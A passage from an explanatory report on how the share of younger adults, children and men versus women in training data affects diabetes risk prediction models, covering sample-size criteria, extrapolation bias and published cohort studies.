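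Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) adds that the two datasets contain thousands of duplicate records and very few missing values, which is unusual for real patient data. The duplicates inflate the count of younger cases without adding information. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that such datasets are intended for benchmarking and development, "not as primary evidence for medical research ...".

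### Common in one group, accurate in another

A model trained on a dataset that exactly matches the population can still work badly for younger adults. Suppose a model predicts the right risk for everyone over 40 and twice the true risk for every younger adult. In the invented cohort, it predicts 80 cases among younger adults when there are 40, and 1,280 cases overall when there are 1,240. The overall error is 3%, which most developers would accept, but the error among younger adults is 100%. A model that predicted no cases among younger adults would also have an overall error of only 3%.

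Most cases are in older people. A model that overestimated risk by 10% among people aged 60 and over would predict 80 extra cases, twice as many as one that doubled every younger adult's risk. Because fitting reduces the total error, it will correct the older group's mistake first and may leave a 30-year-old with a poor estimate.

Accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly, makes the problem harder to see. In the invented cohort, a model that classified everyone as not having diabetes would be 98% accurate among younger adults, 90% at ages 40 to 59 and 80% from age 60. Its accuracy would be highest in the youngest group, where the disease is rarest, although it would miss every case in all three groups.

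High prevalence in an age group does not guarantee that a model will perform well there. In one Kaggle file, Shi and Sun's model was 97.35% accurate at ages 50 to 60, 95.55% at 60 to 70 and 95.14% at 70 to 80, and accuracy also fell with age in the other file. They appear to have balanced cases and non-cases before setting aside the test data, so these figures are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a clinic.

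### How many people a model needs

Since prevalence cannot show whether a dataset has enough younger cases, a developer needs another way to decide. Riley and colleagues have proposed minimum sample sizes for fitting a model with a yes-or-no outcome, which a free software package called pmsampsize calculates. The sample must be large enough to

- estimate the overall risk precisely,
- keep overfitting small, and
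- keep the model's apparent fit close to its true fit.

The developer takes the largest of the three resulting sizes. An overfitted model has picked up chance patterns in the training cohort, so its weights are too large and its predictions too extreme. Its calibration slope is therefore below 1 when it is tested on new people.

The formula for limiting overfitting is

n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S)]

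Here n is the number of people and P is the number of weights the model estimates, not counting the intercept. A yes-or-no predictor such as family history takes one weight, and a smoking variable with three categories takes two. S is the target shrinkage factor, usually 0.9, which means the developer accepts weights about 10% too extreme. R² (the Cox-Snell version) measures how much the predictors improve the model's fit, and the developer has to guess it from earlier models.

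*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 19 weights, an overall risk of 18.5% and an expected R² of 0.356. The study needs 378 people to limit overfitting, 488 to limit the gap between apparent and true fit, and 232 to estimate the overall risk to within five percentage points. It therefore needs the largest of these, 488 people, about 91 of them cases.

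These criteria replace a rule of thumb that called for ten cases per predictor. The example above needs 4.8 cases per weight. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* concerns complications of pregnancy, a rarer outcome (7.6%), and its model has 118 weights. The model needs at least 12,196 people, including about 927 cases, or 7.9 per weight. No fixed ratio suits every model because the number of cases needed per weight depends on how common the outcome is and how well the predictors work.

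### The criteria applied to younger adults

The invented cohort as a whole easily meets the criteria. For a model with ten weights and an expected AUC of 0.80, they require about 630 people, including about 80 cases, far fewer than the cohort has. But a sample of 630 that mirrored the population would include about 126 younger adults, of whom two or three would have diabetes. It would meet the criteria while containing almost no information about diabetes before age 40.

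The results change if the developer applies the criteria to each age group separately. For each group, the table assumes ten weights, an AUC of 0.75, and model scores that follow a bell curve among both cases and non-cases. The AUC is lower than for the whole cohort because age separates cases from non-cases less well within a group.

| Age group | Prevalence | R² | People needed | Cases needed | In the cohort |
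|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 2% | 0.017 | about 5,100 | about 100 | 2,000 people, 40 cases |
| 40–59 | 10% | 0.075 | about 1,150 | about 115 | 4,000 people, 400 cases |
| 60 and over | 20% | 0.126 | about 660 | about 130 | 4,000 people, 800 cases |

The number of cases needed is similar in every group, but cases are so much rarer among younger adults that the cohort needs nearly eight times as many people in that group as in the oldest. It has more than enough people in the two older groups but less than half the younger adults it needs. Its 40 cases among younger adults could support a model with three weights for that group. If the developer fitted all ten weights, the expected calibration slope among younger adults would be about 0.78. Doubling the younger group to 4,000 people would provide enough cases for seven weights.

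With equal groups of 3,333, the younger adults would still be about 1,800 people short, while the oldest group would have five times as many as it needs. Each group needs enough cases for the model the developer wants to fit, which can require very unequal group sizes.

A developer could reach 5,100 younger adults in two ways. A sample that mirrors the population would need about 25,500 people, since one in five would be under 40. Alternatively, the developer could keep the present cohort and recruit about 3,100 more younger adults, for a total of 13,100. The larger sample gives the right average risk without adjustment. The smaller one over-represents younger adults, so the developer has to weight the results to the population's age mix when reporting overall performance.

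The usual margin of five percentage points for overall risk is too wide for a low-prevalence group. If the risk is 2%, any estimate from 0% to 7% would fall within that margin, and 31 younger adults would be enough on that criterion alone. A margin of half a percentage point is more sensible and requires about 3,000 younger adults.

National surveys also include few young adults with undiagnosed diabetes. Gwira and colleagues found a prevalence of 1.3% at ages 20 to 39. At that rate, finding 100 cases would require about 7,700 people in that age group, or eleven NHANES rounds of the size they used. Many developers pool older rounds, but diabetes has become more common in younger people, so the pooled prevalence may be too low for today's younger adults.

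### Borrowing information from older people

The table shows what developers would need to fit a separate model for each age group, but few do so. Most fit one model to everyone, with a single weight for each risk factor. The 1,200 cases over 40 then help to estimate the weight for body mass index, and the 40 younger cases mainly help to estimate how low the risk is before 40. If a given increase in body mass index multiplies the odds by the same amount at every age, younger adults benefit from this shared weight.

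If the effect differs with age, the model needs interaction terms, and the number of younger cases required moves back towards the number in the table. The argument from prevalence depends mainly on how far estimates for younger adults can safely rely on data from older ones, and prevalence provides no evidence about this.

Riley and colleagues found the same trade-off with ethnicity in a model for acute kidney injury among intensive care patients. They calculated a 95% uncertainty interval for each person's risk, the range that probably contains the true risk. When they left ethnicity out of the model, the minimum sample size was 511 people, which gave intervals averaging 0.17 wide for both White and Asian patients. When they included ethnicity, the minimum rose to 795 people, which gave an average width of 0.13 for White patients and 0.35 for Asian patients, who made up about 2% of the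 sample.

The model without ethnicity looks fairer, but its intervals are trustworthy only if ethnicity makes no difference once the other predictors are known. Similarly, a diabetes model that ignores how risk factors change with age can give younger adults narrow intervals that miss the true risk. Riley and colleagues had much less reason to worry about the smaller groups when they used all 20,413 patients in the available dataset, even with ethnicity included.

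### Precision near the decision threshold

A model that meets the minimum criteria is reasonably reliable across a population, but its estimate for an individual can still be very uncertain. Riley and colleagues therefore propose a further five-step check.

1. The developer lists the core predictors, including any that matter for fairness, such as age and sex.
2. The developer describes how those predictors occur together in the target population.
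3. The developer assumes a plausible model linking them to the outcome, perhaps an earlier published one.
4. From these, the software calculates how much information an average person's record contributes.
5. The software then works out how wide each person's uncertainty interval would be at a given sample size.

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 younger adults have both obesity and a parent or sibling with diabetes, and that 8 of those 100 have diabetes. A model that estimates this subgroup's risk from those records alone would get 8%, with an interval from about 4% to 15%. If the threshold for offering a blood test is 10%, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the fitted model would offer these people a test even though their true risk is below the threshold.

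Doubling the number of younger adults would narrow the interval to between 5% and 13% and cut the chance of a wrong decision to about 17%. Having ten times as many younger adults would cut that chance to about 2%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

How much precision a model needs depends on the decision. Riley and colleagues worked through a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, which has three yes-or-no predictors and an overall risk of 5.9%. The minimum criteria gave a sample size of 453 people, with 27 cases. At that size, a small group with a risk of 49% had an interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every interval to 10 percentage points or less would take 9,126 people. But doctors would consider preventive treatment at a risk of about 6%, and the whole interval for the high-risk group is well above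 that, so 453 people were probably enough. If the threshold were 20%, Riley and colleagues would want about 1,224 people.

Most younger adults have a risk far below any likely screening threshold, so a wide interval may make no difference to them. Precision matters most for the few with several risk factors, whose risk lies close to the threshold. A developer recruiting more younger adults would do better to seek out people with overweight or a family history of diabetes than to add more people at very low risk. These recruits must be chosen for their risk factors and not because they already have diabetes, and the model must include those risk factors. Otherwise, the distortion in the clinic example will return.

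### Planning with simulation

The formulas above assume ordinary logistic regression. They do not cover machine-learning methods such as random forests (combinations of many decision trees), which often need more data. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works with any modelling technique. The developer specifies a plausible "reference model" of how the predictors determine risk and uses it to simulate a target population, typically of at least 100,000 people. The computer then draws a training cohort of the planned size, fits the model exactly as the developer intends to, and tests it on the simulated population, overall and within subgroups. It repeats this at least 1,000 times.

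Repeating the simulation matters because one unlucky sample can produce a poor model even when the average result is good. Riley and colleagues suggest setting a target, such as a 90% chance that the calibration slope will fall between 0.9 and 1.1. A developer worried about younger adults can set the same target for people aged 20 to 39 and increase the number of people in that group until the simulation meets it. If the developer plans to resample the training data, the simulation can include that step.

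For models that predict new diabetes over several years, the second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) adapts the earlier five-step method to outcomes that develop over time.

All of these methods need a guess about how risk factors act in younger adults, and developers often lack the data to know this. A developer can test the guess by running the simulation with the same weights at every age, then with larger or smaller weights for body mass index or family history before 40. If the required number of younger adults changes little, the guess is harmless. Otherwise, the developer should plan for the larger number or restrict the model to ages with sufficient data.

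## Whether including younger patients prevents age bias

A model fitted only to older people has to extrapolate to younger people, and its predictions for them can be badly wrong. This is the best reason to recruit younger adults. But adding their records corrects the model only if its formula lets risk vary with age as it really does, and only if the records are accurate.

### Extrapolating to younger ages

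Suppose a developer has only the two older groups of the invented cohort and treats everyone in them as aged 50 or 70. The risk is 10% at 50 and 20% at 70. In the simplest logistic model, the score (the logarithm of the odds) rises by the same amount with each year of age. The developer can then calculate the predicted risk at age 30 in three steps.

1. A risk of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.20, and a risk of 20% to a score of −1.39.
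2. The score therefore rises by 0.81 in 20 years.
3. Going back 20 years from age 50 gives −2.20 − 0.81 = −3.01, which is a risk of 4.7%.

If the true risk at 30 is 2%, the model predicts 94 cases among the 2,000 younger adults instead of 40. The developer cannot detect this error from their own data, because the model fits both older groups perfectly.

In the English records behind QDiabetes, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland found 5.75 new cases per 1,000 person-years at ages 50 to 54 and 8.81 at ages 70 to 74, a rise of 53% in 20 years. If incidence had risen by the same proportion over the previous 20 years, it would have been 3.75 at ages 30 to 34, more than three times the observed rate of 1.11. Incidence rises steeply in early adulthood and more slowly later, so a trend fitted only to older ages overestimates incidence in younger adults.

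### Adding younger patients to a rigid formula

Suppose the developer now adds the 2,000 younger adults, treats them all as aged 30, and refits the model. The table shows the predicted risks for several versions.

| Model | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Straight line, no younger adults | 4.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Straight line, 2,000 younger adults | 3.3% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
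| Straight line, 20,000 younger adults | 2.3% | 7.3% | 21.3% |
| Curve, 2,000 younger adults | 2.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Including the younger adults makes their predicted risk more accurate, but it is still too high, and the prediction at 50 becomes too low. A straight line cannot pass through three points that lie on a curve, so the fit spreads the error across the groups. Recruiting ten times as many younger adults almost corrects their predicted risk but shifts the bias to the middle group, where the model predicts 294 cases instead of the actual 400.

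The curve in the last row adds a single term to the formula:

score = −2.20 + 1.25x − 0.44x², where x = (age − 50) / 20

The extra term lets the score rise quickly with age at first and more slowly later. Fitting it requires the younger adults' records, because many curves pass through the points at 50 and 70, and each gives a different risk at 30. The curve is unreliable outside the ages it was fitted to, and it starts to fall at about age 78 whether or not the real risk does.

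Age can change the effect of other risk factors too. Suppose obesity multiplies the odds of diabetes by 6 before age 40 and by 2.5 afterwards, and that 500 of the 2,000 younger adults have obesity. About 26 of the 40 younger cases would be among those 500, a risk of 5.3%. A model with one weight for obesity would learn a multiplier close to 2.5, since 1,200 of the 1,240 cases are in people over 40. Even if it predicted the right total for the younger group, it would predict only 18 cases among the 500, a risk of 3.6%. A clinic with a threshold of 5% would test none of the 500. An interaction term between age and obesity would correct this.

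A risk factor's effect can change greatly with age. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland found that among men, in the version of QDiabetes that uses fasting glucose, taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) was associated with a 141% higher risk of diabetes at age 35, 66% at 45, 30% at 55 and 15% at 65. Probably not all of this extra risk comes from the drug, because doctors prescribe statins to people who are already more likely to develop diabetes. The cause matters little for prediction, but a single weight fitted mostly to older men would miss most of the extra risk associated with statins at 35. Body mass index and family history also had stronger effects at younger ages.

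### Separate equations for three US cohorts

Alva, Hoerger and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying risk for type 2 diabetes in different age cohorts*, fitted the same logistic model separately to four age groups. Their data came from three long-running US studies of heart disease that also recorded new cases of diabetes. CARDIA recruited people aged 18 to 30 from 1985, ARIC recruited people aged 45 to 64 from 1987, and the Cardiovascular Health Study recruited people aged 65 and over from 1989. None recruited people aged 31 to 44, so Alva and colleagues formed the fourth group from CARDIA participants who were still free of diabetes ten years later, when they were 28 to 40.

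They fitted a simple equation based on facts people can report themselves, such as body mass index and family history, and an enhanced equation that added blood tests and measured blood pressure.

| Age at start | Follow-up | People | New cases | AUC, simple | AUC, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 10 years | 4,039 | 171 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 28–40 | 10 years | 2,813 | 188 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
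| 45–64 | 9 years | 8,875 | 836 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 65 and over | 7 years | 3,094 | 150 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Blood tests clearly improved discrimination in the two oldest groups but only slightly in the youngest, partly because fasting glucose had a smaller weight in the youngest group. A fasting glucose 10 mg/dL higher multiplied the odds of diabetes by about 3.0 at ages 45 to 64 and by about 1.4 at ages 18 to 30. A model that gave everyone the middle-aged weight would overstate the importance of small glucose differences between people in their twenties.

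Alva and colleagues then applied each group's equation to the other groups. The simple equation fitted to people aged 45 to 64 had an AUC of 0.78 among people aged 28 to 40, close to the 0.79 of that group's own equation. Among people aged 18 to 30, its AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.72 for their own equation. Weights fitted to middle-aged people seem to rank people in their thirties well but people in their twenties poorly.

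They also concluded that equations from older cohorts overpredict risk in younger ones and that equations from younger cohorts underpredict it in older ones. The simple equation from people aged 65 and over gave the youngest group a yearly risk of 0.63%, compared with 0.44% from that group's own equation. The equation from the youngest group gave the oldest a yearly risk of 0.50% instead of 0.72%.

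These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Before the comparison, Alva and colleagues refitted each equation's constant to the new cohort. A logistic model with a refitted constant reproduces the cohort's average risk over the whole follow-up, so such large gaps should have disappeared. The ratio of 0.63 to 0.44 is 1.43, the same as the ratio of ten years of follow-up to seven, and the gap in the opposite direction matches it too. The conversion to yearly risk most likely used the follow-up time of the cohort that supplied the equation. The direction of the conclusion is still plausible for equations used without refitting, given the English incidence figures. The loss of discrimination is the firmer result because neither the constant nor the conversion affects it.

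The cohorts also differ in ways other than age. Black participants made up 49% of the youngest group, 17% of the group aged 45 to 64 and 4% of the oldest. The studies recruited in different towns, and people who were 25 in 1985 grew up in different conditions from people who were 70 in 1989. The two CARDIA groups are the closest to a fair comparison, because they are largely the same people ten years apart. Even there, weights fitted at ages 18 to 30 gave an AUC of 0.74 at ages 28 to 40, compared with 0.79 for weights fitted at those ages. But diet, weight and medical practice also changed over that decade.

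Alva and colleagues fitted four separate equations by age rather than one combined model. Their results show that risk factors can work differently at different ages, but not whether a combined model with age interactions would have done as well.

### Cohorts that span adulthood

QDiabetes is such a combined model, covering ages 25 to 84 with curves and age interactions, though it has separate equations for men and women. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland report that they built it on data from 8.87 million people in their abstract, but 8,186,705 in the text. The lower figure is more credible, because the text starts with 8.64 million people and the listed exclusions reduce that to 8,186,705.

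The records include 19,828 new cases at ages 25 to 39 (11% of the total), 83,355 at ages 40 to 59, and 75,131 at age 60 and over. A ten-weight model for younger adults would need roughly 100 cases, and the youngest group has nearly 200 times that many.

When Hippisley-Cox and Coupland tested the model on other general practices, it discriminated best among people under 40, the group with the fewest cases, and worst among those aged 60 and over. Age itself may partly explain this. Incidence more than quadruples between ages 25 to 29 and 35 to 39, so age helps to rank people within the youngest group. From 60 to 84, incidence stays between about 6 and 9 per 1,000, so age helps much less.

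Hippisley-Cox and Coupland also judged the model well calibrated by age group. However, the version without a blood test underestimated average ten-year risk, predicting 3.62% for women against an observed 4.21%, and 4.97% for men against 5.56%. They also warn that the model probably overestimates risk in elderly people because it does not account for deaths. A person who dies can no longer develop diabetes, but the method treats them as if they were still at risk. The observed risk was calculated using a method with the same weakness, so the comparison could not show how large the error is. Including more elderly patients would not correct this error.

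According to HCPLive's *Machine Learning Model Predicts Type 2 Diabetes Risk* (2026), Luis Rodriguez and colleagues studied an even younger population at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system. They used the records of 3,365,464 adults aged 18 to 70 in Northern California, with a median age of 39. Their model combines several methods for predicting when an event will happen. It uses routine data such as age, weight, blood glucose and medications, along with neighbourhood data such as access to healthy food. In validation, it had an AUC of 0.883. The average predicted one-year risk was 1.03%, compared with an observed 1.01%.

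HCPLive gives no results by age. A close match overall can hide a large error among younger adults, so these figures are not enough to tell how well the model works for them.

Neither study fitted a second version of its model without the younger adults. The results therefore show that training on a broad cohort can produce a good model, but not how much of its quality comes from including younger people.

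### One model or one for each age group

A developer who doubts that one formula can suit all ages could fit a separate model to each age group. Karashima, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of Age-Specific algorithms for diabetes prediction*, compared this approach with a single model for all ages. They used health checkups of 175,803 people aged 40 and over in the Japanese city of Kanazawa, 4,213 of whom developed diabetes within three years. They then tested the models on 17,575 people in another city, Hakui.

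Of the methods tested, LightGBM performed best. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each reducing the errors of the earlier ones. In the Hakui data, the model for all ages had a higher AUC than the age-specific models for people in their forties, fifties and sixties, but the age-specific models did better for people in their seventies and for those aged 80 and over.

The result for people in their forties follows from the shortage of cases. The Kanazawa data included 4,981 people of that age, of whom only 31 developed diabetes. Karashima and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for testing, so their model for this group was trained on about 25 cases. The model for all ages was trained on more than 3,000, and the patterns it learned from older people apparently applied to people in their forties too. The comparison is very uncertain because the Hakui data had only six cases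 in this age group, which gives an AUC of 0.85 a margin of error of almost 0.2.

Case counts do not explain the rest of the pattern. The group in their sixties had more cases (1,156) than the group aged 80 and over (933), but only the older group did better with its own model. Old age may change how the risk factors work. Another possible reason is that the ten predictors kept in the all-age model did not include age, so the model could adjust for age only indirectly, for example through an estimate of kidney function that depends partly on age. A combined model that included age might have closed the gap.

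Karashima and colleagues list their lack of data on people under 40 as a limitation. If their result for people in their forties also holds at younger ages, a separate model for younger adults would usually be a mistake unless the cohort is very large. A single model trained on all ages, and allowed to fit age differences where the data support them, makes better use of the few younger cases.

### When a group's share of the data matters

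Researchers in machine learning fairness have studied how much a group gains from more data of its own. Four of the most useful studies are not about diabetes, so a developer still has to check whether their findings hold for diabetes data.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for a model's error in one group:

error = σ² / n₁^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n₁ is the number of people from the group in the training data and n is the total number of people. The value of σ² sets how much the group depends on its own data, and τ² sets how much it benefits from anyone's data. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks, and δ is the error that remains no matter how much data there is.

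Suppose that σ² is 20, τ² is 50, both exponents are 1 and δ is 0.03. In a cohort of 10,000 that includes 2,000 younger adults, the model's error for younger adults is 20/2,000 + 50/10,000 + 0.03 = 0.045. Adding 2,000 younger adults would reduce this error to about 0.039, but adding 2,000 older people would reduce it only to about 0.044. No amount of data would reduce it below 0.03. If σ² were zero, younger and older recruits would reduce the error for younger adults equally. If the developer fitted separate models for the two groups, τ² would be zero and recruiting older people would not reduce the error for younger adults.

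Rolf and colleagues show that when these values are the same for every group, the mix that minimizes the average error across the population gives small groups more than their share, because the first few thousand people from a group reduce the error more than the next few thousand. In the invented cohort, with separate models and an exponent of 1, the best share for younger adults would be 26% instead of 20%. But the values are unlikely to be the same for every group in diabetes, since outcomes vary far more among older people. The formula is also difficult to use because small changes in the data can greatly change the estimates of its values.

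*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's error into noise, bias and variance, each with its own remedy.

- Noise is the part of the outcome that the predictors cannot explain. Reducing it requires measuring something new, such as a blood test.
- Bias is the error that comes from a formula too rigid to fit the group, like the straight line in the example above. The remedy is a more flexible model.
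- Variance is the error that comes from the chance make-up of the training cohort. The remedy is more data from the group.

Recruiting more younger patients mainly reduces variance. Their records can also allow a more flexible formula, but the developer has to choose it.

The division also explains why the total error in each age group can mislead. One measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. If a model knows only age, the noise is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for younger adults and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for people aged 60 and over. Predicting 4.7% instead of 2% for younger adults adds only 0.0007. A developer who compared total errors would find the model's error about eight times smaller for younger adults, although it predicts more than double their actual risk.

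Chen and colleagues suggest plotting a learning curve to see whether more data would help. The developer trains the model on larger and larger samples, records each group's error and extends the curve beyond the available data. If the error among younger adults is still falling when all their records are in use, more records from younger adults should help. If it has levelled off, the developer should look for a better formula or better predictors. With only 40 younger cases, the curve will be very rough.

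Experiments that directly vary a group's share of the training data have given mixed results. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on a random sample of the data, then continued training them on 11 datasets of equal size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The data were chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and images of handwritten digits.

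The model detected fluid around the lungs equally well on older people's X-rays whether its later training included only older patients, or none. On the skin images, accuracy for pictures from one source was almost ten points lower when the later training left that source out. The best predictor of how much a group's share of the training data mattered was whether the model's internal representation of the images separated the groups among people with the same outcome. The group's rarity, its number of cases, and the model's initial performance on it were not consistent predictors.

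Alloula and colleagues do not test tabular health data, but their explanation suggests that age should matter more for diabetes than for fluid on an X-ray. Fluid looks much the same at 30 and at 70, whereas risk factor patterns differed by age in the cohorts that Alva and colleagues studied. The X-ray result also offers limited reassurance, because the models had already been trained on patients of all ages before the experiment began. In addition, the measure was the average of the accuracy among cases and among non-cases, which gives little information about whether predicted risks are correct.

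In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed up to 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, but left the test data intact. In most datasets, this barely changed the gap in sensitivity between that group and the rest. In German credit records, where the disadvantaged group was people aged 25 or under, the gap was 0.07 with all the young applicants in the training data and 0.06 with none. The gap grew significantly in only two comparisons, both between men and women. It rose from 0.01 to 0.06 on chest X-rays and from 0.08 to 0.21 in a dataset on income.

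The credit result is weak evidence about age. The gap varied by about 0.1 between repetitions, enough to hide a moderate effect. The models also did not take the group attribute as an input, so the credit model did not use age. In a diabetes model, age is usually one of the strongest predictors, and the model cannot learn its effect below 40 from a cohort without younger people.

Errors in the labels did much more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, the gap in the income dataset rose from 0.08 to 0.21, the same increase as when they removed all the women. When they relabelled every such case, the gap between younger and older credit applicants rose from 0.07 to 0.25. At the 20% error rate, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the group was left out than when it was included, though most of the differences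 were within the variation between repetitions.

Medical records label people with undiagnosed diabetes as not having it. If a developer added the 2,000 younger adults with labels from diagnoses, and their cases were diagnosed at the worldwide rate that Stafford and colleagues estimated for younger people, the data would show about 10 cases instead of 40. A flexible model would learn a risk of 0.5%, a quarter of the true risk. Without the younger adults, the straight line gave 4.7%, more than twice the true risk. In this example, including younger patients with poor labels replaces an overestimate with a proportionally larger underestimate, which is more dangerous because it keeps people from being tested.

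The remaining experiment does concern diabetes, but its models predict glucose levels in people who already have type 1. Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, used glucose sensor readings from 101 White and 104 Black participants in the United States. For each participant, they trained models on 100 other people, in 11 mixes from all Black to all White, to predict glucose an hour ahead. Going from all-Black to all-White training data increased the typical error, which was about 2 mmol/L, by 0.04 mmol/L more for Black participants than for White participants. This difference was statistically significant but very small, and no longer significant after they adjusted each model to the individual's own readings.

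### Mixing children's and adults' data

Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues (2023) state in *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence* that combining adults' and children's data introduces age bias, and they advise against it unless there is a clear reason. One of their cases is an algorithm trained on public chest X-rays of adults and children, without age labels, and then used only on adults. They present a framework called ACCEPT-AI for research that uses children's data, and they ask researchers who combine the data to state why they did so and whether they used one algorithm or several.

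Muralidharan and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm trained on children's heart scans worked better for children than one trained on adults' scans. They did not run an experiment themselves. The cited result supports collecting children's data, but it does not show that training on a mix of children's and adults' data harms either group.

Suppose a developer adds 2,000 children, 6 of whom (0.3%) have diabetes, to the invented cohort. If the model doesn't use age, the average predicted risk falls from 12.4% to 10.4%, and the model underestimates adults' risk by about a sixth. If it uses a straight line for age, the children pull the line down in middle age, as the younger adults did in the table. If it has a separate term for children, the adults' average risk stays correct. The warning therefore applies to models that ignore age or handle it rigidly, as in the X-ray case, which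 had no age labels.

Even with a separate term, the model may share its other weights between children and adults, although the appropriate weights can differ sharply between the two groups. Doctors judge a child's body mass index against that of other children of the same age and sex, so a value of 24 means something different at age 8 than at 48. Most diabetes in young children is also type 1, so including their cases would lower the model's weight on obesity.

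The glucose experiment partly tests, with real patients, whether including younger people prevents age bias. Of the 205 participants, 82 (40%) were under 18, and Thomsen and colleagues chose the training groups by race, so children and adults were mixed. The typical error was 0.48 mmol/L higher for children than for adults, about 12 times the effect of the racial mix. Adjusting the models to each person's own readings reduced the difference to 0.41 mmol/L. Because the training groups included children, the gap did not come from leaving them out.

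But the experiment cannot show that mixing caused the gap, because Thomsen and colleagues did not train models on children or adults alone. Children's glucose may simply be harder to predict, which would be noise in the sense Chen and colleagues use. Mixing did not seem to hurt overall, since models trained only on a participant's own readings had errors about 0.5 mmol/L higher than models trained on other people of all ages.

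There is little reason to train an adult diabetes risk model on children, since they are outside the target population. A developer who uses the Kaggle files, or any other dataset that includes children, should remove the children's records before fitting the model. Teenagers close to adulthood are a harder case. Those with type 2 could help to estimate risk at 18 or 20, where adult cases are very scarce, but only if the records separate type 2 from type 1 and the model includes age in a flexible form.

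## How the mix of men and women affects the model

Having too few men or too few women in a training cohort usually harms a model less than having too few younger adults. In the English records behind QDiabetes, men developed type 2 diabetes at a rate of 4.75 per 1,000 person-years, about a third higher than the rate of 3.61 in women, whereas incidence at ages 70 to 74 was nearly 19 times that at ages 25 to 29. A cohort with twice as many women as men will therefore still have plenty of cases in both sexes. It is harder to determine whether the same risk factors predict diabetes equally in men and women.

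### Where men and women differ

Body size is the clearest example. In *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026) followed three cohorts of adults: Ghanaians in Ghana and abroad, residents of Soweto in South Africa, and residents of northern Sweden. In Soweto, women had a mean body mass index of 32.4 and men 24.9, although their waists were almost the same size. In Sweden, men had a slightly higher body mass index than women (26.1 against 24.6) and much larger waists. Yet men and women did not differ significantly in how often they developed dysglycaemia (prediabetes or diabetes) in any of the three cohorts.

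The invented detection rule adds 0.08 to the score for each point of body mass index. In Soweto, the 7.5-point gap would make the average woman's predicted odds about 1.8 times the average man's. A term for sex could cancel that error, but if the developer then used the model in Sweden, the same term would give women about half the predicted odds of men, other things being equal.

Other risk factors also have different weights for men and women. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland estimated separate hazard ratios for each sex in the version of QDiabetes without a blood test. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the rate of new diagnoses when the other predictors stay the same.

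| Characteristic | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black African ethnicity (compared with white or not recorded) | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| Parent, sibling or child with diabetes | 1.70 | 1.91 |
| Treated high blood pressure | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| Heavy smoking (compared with non-smoking) | 1.71 | 1.57 |
| Statins | 1.93 | 1.79 |

Most of these differences between the sexes are modest, but the one for Black African ethnicity is larger. A single weight for both sexes would give a hazard ratio of about 1.6, which is roughly a fifth too high for women and a fifth too low for men.

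Two strong predictors exist only in women. A history of gestational diabetes multiplied the rate of diabetes by 4.59, and polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that can disrupt ovulation, multiplied it by 1.41. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland give the example of a white woman of 40 with a body mass index of 30 and a family history of diabetes. Her ten-year risk is 3.6%, below the English threshold for testing of 5.6%. With polycystic ovary syndrome her risk is 5.0%, and with a history of gestational diabetes as well it is 21.1%, so she would go untested under a model without these predictors.

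Few cohorts are large enough to estimate a weight for gestational diabetes. Only 0.4% of the women in the QDiabetes records had a recorded history of it, so a cohort of 10,000 people, half of them women, would include about 20 women with that history. A developer with a cohort of that size would do better to take the weight from a larger study. Age can also hide the effect of a predictor. Women with polycystic ovary syndrome developed diabetes at about the same rate as women in general (3.85 against 3.61 per 1,000 person-years), probably because those with a recorded diagnosis were younger. Their extra risk appears only after adjustment for age and the other predictors.

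### Three ways to include sex

The simplest design is one pooled model with a term for sex, which raises or lowers risk by the same factor whatever a person's other risk factors are. The developer can also add interactions between sex and chosen risk factors, or fit separate equations for men and women. In ordinary logistic regression, a model in which sex interacts with every predictor gives the same predictions as two separate equations.

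The designs need different amounts of data. Suppose a model has ten weights apart from sex, and that men and women both have a 12.4% prevalence and an expected AUC of 0.80. The formula for limiting overfitting then gives these minimum sizes:

| Design | Weights | People needed if half are men | People needed if 30% are men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with a sex term | 11 | about 690 | about 690 |
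| Pooled, with a sex term and three interactions | 14 | about 880 | about 880 |
| Separate equations | 10 for each sex | about 1,260 | about 2,100 |

Separate equations need the most people, about 630 of each sex. For a pooled model, the formula uses only the total number of people, so its result does not change when men are scarce, but the estimates of the interactions become less certain. In a cohort that is half men, estimating the difference between men's and women's weights takes about four times as many people as estimating one shared weight with the same precision. If 30% are men, it takes nearly five times as many.

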